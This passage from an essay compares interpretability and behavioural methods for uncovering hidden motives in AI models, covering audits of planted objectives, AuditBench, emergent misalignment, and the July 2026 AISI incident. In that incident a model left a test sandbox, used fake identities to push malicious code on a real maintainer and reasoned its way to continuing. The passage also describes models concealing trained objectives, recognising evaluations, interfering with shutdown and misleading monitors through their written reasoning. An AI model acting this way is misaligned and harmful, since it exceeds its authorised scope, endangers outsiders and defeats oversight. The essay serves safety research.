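Knowing how the networks were trained also allowed good predictions in some cases. All 60 of the one-layer networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned the counting rule, so anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the next one without examining its internals. In other cases this knowledge was a poor guide, because changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples sometimes made a difference of more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings a network rejected. Li and colleagues found that adding attention patterns to the training settings improved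 the predictions.

The researchers flattened the networks' attention, so that every head attended equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less well, which suggests that this head had helped them apply it. Networks with another type followed the rule better, so that head had interfered with the rule, even though its presence was a good predictor that a network would follow it.

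Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effect there was only weakly related to its effect on new strings. Intervening on an AI while it processes safe inputs may therefore not show which parts of it would matter when it had a takeover option. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist and are content to predict without identifying a cause. But a marker that isn't a cause can stop working if something, such as a new training method, changes the correlation behind it. They could also confirm that their marker worked by trying the new strings, but there is no safe way to run the equivalent test for takeover.

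### Objectives that researchers have hidden

With full-sized language models, researchers usually plant a flaw and see who can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented a list of biases that the programs scoring a model's answers in training might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a model on made-up documents describing these biases, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also began exploiting biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing its scorers rather than separate tricks. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

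Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of behavioural tests, feature dictionaries and searches through the data. The fourth had only black-box access and didn't find it.

This result does not show that white-box access made the difference, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Some of the training documents described the biases outright, so a team could learn a great deal from them without examining any activations. Training data is evidence of how a mind was made, as in Byrnes's objection to Carlsmith, and is neither internal nor behavioural evidence. A fairer test would have included a team with the data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data.

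A later result partly fills this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. At least in this case, the activations contained usable evidence of the hidden flaw.

The original researchers also tried a range of techniques on their model after its secret had been revealed. One successful technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. They had trained it to keep the secret when it spoke as the assistant, and this training didn't fully carry over to other roles. A purely behavioural method can therefore get around concealment if it finds a situation that the concealment training didn't cover.

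### When the simpler method wins

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of method more directly. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, some gave advice that made sense only if the user was a woman, but said they didn't know the user's sex when asked. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using different techniques.

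A black-box technique did best in most of these settings. The tester writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "The secret is", and lets the model continue. A model will often finish such a sentence even if it would refuse to begin one. The white-box techniques, which included sparse autoencoders and a method that converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely, also helped the auditor do better than it could with simple questioning.

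The winning technique is black-box, but it requires more access than an ordinary user has, because the developer must let testers write the start of the model's answers. It also exploits a weakness in how the model hides things. A model trained to recover from a bad opening would be harder to catch this way, and the white-box techniques might then do better. The result therefore depends on the particular tools and ways of hiding being compared.

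*AuditBench* (2026) extends the comparison to many more models. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to some country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the researchers measured how often it identified the planted behaviour with each set.

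The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools helped in some cases. But some tools that produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately didn't make the agent more successful. An agent may not use such a tool, or may miss the one informative line among many irrelevant ones. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that their AI forecasters didn't make better predictions when they could read activations.

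This is evidence about how useful the tools are to the AI agents that currently use them. It doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. A better investigator could change the ranking with the same models and tools.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these rankings depend on flaws that researchers planted. *AuditBench* planted each behaviour in more than one way and found that the method made a large difference. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it. Better training in concealment also made investigation harder. If the choice between two artificial methods matters this much, results for planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own.

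Planting a flaw in a model may make the flaw unusually visible from inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of narrowly retrained models with those of the originals on the first few words of texts unrelated to the retraining. The difference was often enough to reveal what the retraining had been about. The trace became weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the training examples, and ordinary training is much more mixed than anything in these experiments. White-box tools may therefore look better on model organisms than they would on a motive that formed gradually among thousands of other things.

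Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones in some ways, because researchers often train their models to deny them, whereas many natural flaws are not concealed. For example, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages did so openly, and a tool for examining its internals suggested a cause that investigators then confirmed in the training data. But investigators choose which natural cases to publish, and nobody knows how many flaws the same tools have missed.

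### Misconduct that nobody had predicted

In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model in one narrow bad habit had unexpectedly made it behave badly in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with code that contained security holes, without telling the user. When they then asked it about other things, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind.

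Behavioural experiments partly explained this. In one version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the resulting model didn't misbehave more widely. The wider misconduct seems to have depended on what the examples implied about whoever was writing the code. In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its wider misconduct also appeared only with that phrase. Someone who tested that model without knowing the phrase would have found little wrong with it.

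A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this sort of training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A small number of features had become more active. The researchers called the most important one a "toxic persona" feature because it responded strongly to text in the voices of morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misbehaviour.

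Neither kind of research had predicted the original result. People had studied GPT-4o's behaviour heavily, and the character that the feature represents was presumably already in the network, but nobody had concluded that some bad code would bring it out. The researchers at OpenAI knew which models to compare and what to look for because behavioural tests had already shown that something was wrong.

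Once they had the feature, it gave a kind of early warning. When they trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect material, the feature became more active at proportions of incorrect material too low for their behavioural test to detect any misalignment. Persona vectors, described earlier, can give a warning even before the retraining. Behavioural researchers have also improved their forecasts. After the first result, others got the same effect by training models on bad medical or financial advice, and a developer who knows this can now expect trouble from similar new data without examining any activations.

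So with either approach, researchers learned to predict emergent misalignment only after it had happened once. That first case was harmless in a laboratory, but learning to predict an AI takeover only after one had happened would be too late.

### The July 2026 incident

The most thorough recent attempt to test a leading model's motives followed an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network, and had left internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, using false identities to pressure that person to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions. There were 19 such actions in total,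 and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake about who was real, or it may have been so set on completing the task that it adopted whatever belief let it continue. Both explanations fit the original transcript.

To separate them, Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model knew. When the record of a task gets too long for a model to take in, the system replaces it with a summary and the model continues from that. The investigators took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection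 or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model that had only been misinformed should have stopped once it had the right information.

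They found further evidence in the model's arguments. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, which it took as a sign of an artificial world. The investigators listed 15 types of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models gave fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more inclined to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though it had learned nothing that supported this.

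Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", and that the motive was most likely to complete its task. Their study is a good example of how behavioural science can investigate motives. They started with two explanations that fitted the same conduct, found a change in circumstances for which the explanations predicted different conduct, and made that change. Their conclusion about where the motive came from is weaker, because the Institute didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

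Other models showed the same gap between words and actions to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The finding depends somewhat on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The Institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such conduct was. In each one, a model had a legitimate target and the opportunity to attack an outsider instead:

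| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Models with similar scores sometimes refrained from attacking for different reasons. In their reasoning, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but a forecaster who had read their reasoning would expect GPT-5.5 to do worse if attacking became easier, and would expect the same of a successor that was better at overcoming obstacles. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with that.

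The reason newer Claude models scored so much better than Mythos 5 is less clear. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this far more often. Their higher scores may therefore reflect better motives or recognition of the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

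The Institute's evidence was the models' actions, written reasoning and answers. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the models under investigation and are hard to verify. They had no internal reading of how Mythos 5 represented the maintainer when it attacked. The model may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout and attacked regardless, or the question may have prompted it to consider something that had played no part in its decisions. An internal reading during the attack might show which happened. This matters for choosing a remedy, since a reminder could help a model that isn't considering that the maintainer is a real person, but would do little for one that knows this and attacks anyway.

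Anthropic, which has the weights and training records, published its own investigation on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. It examines the worst transcript closely and then the other eight, so it too relies mainly on what the model did and wrote. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

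The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Behaviour in the same scenarios can't settle this, because the newer models would pass under either explanation. Intervening on the models' internals to suppress their recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would give more direct evidence.

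Anthropic had also examined some earlier incidents of its own and found that its automatic monitor would probably have missed one, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which made the action look legitimate. Reasoning that a model distorts to suit its task can mislead people even if the model doesn't intend to deceive them. This makes written reasoning weaker evidence about motives, though it has so far been the most useful evidence available in real incidents.

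### What researchers now expect from each

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team when he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in May 2025. He thought that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing, as things stood, could give high confidence that a much more capable system wasn't deceiving people. Such a system might recognise when it was being tested. Interpretability tools leave part of a network's computation unexplained, so a search that finds no deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because they may not all fail in the same cases.

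In March 2025 his team had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training examples. That December it set out what it called a pragmatic approach, which no longer aimed at full reverse engineering. Researchers would start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, even if it ignored the model's internals, and judge the work by whether it solved the problem.

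In one of the team's own investigations, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a Gemini model that had interfered with an attempt to shut it down in a test by Palisade Research, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning and saw that it seemed confused about which of its instructions took priority. When they clarified this, the model stopped interfering. They had explained an apparently sinister motive without advanced tools. But the model had written its reasons down, so the case provides little evidence about models that conceal theirs.

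Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He argues that methods tuned to current problems may fail without warning on future models, whereas a real understanding of how a network works should carry over to untested situations. Gao and his colleagues have made some progress towards this. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and found compact circuits that carry out simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right kind of mark. They could check a circuit by removing the rest of the model and seeing whether the circuit still worked. These models are tiny compared with the leading ones, and expensive to train for what they can do.

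Anthropic has been more optimistic about timing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The comparisons published since don't suggest this is close, though the tools have improved a good deal and Anthropic now uses them in its audits.

The bracket experiment is the ambitious side's best evidence that internals can predict what familiar behaviour can't, but the reading that worked was a correlation across many networks, and causal experiments on the same networks were misleading. *AuditBench* supports the pragmatists, but it measures how well investigators find planted behaviours that a model will show if asked the right question. Its ranking of tools may not apply to an AI that misbehaves only when it has a real takeover option.

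In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) doubt that mechanistic tools have unique value and that "model psychology", which studies a model's dispositions through its behaviour, is sufficient. They say that models capable of undermining human control are now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Their priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide its abilities or its misalignment. They also want independent testers to have secure access to models, which would allow people other than the developers to compare internal and behavioural evidence from the most capable systems.
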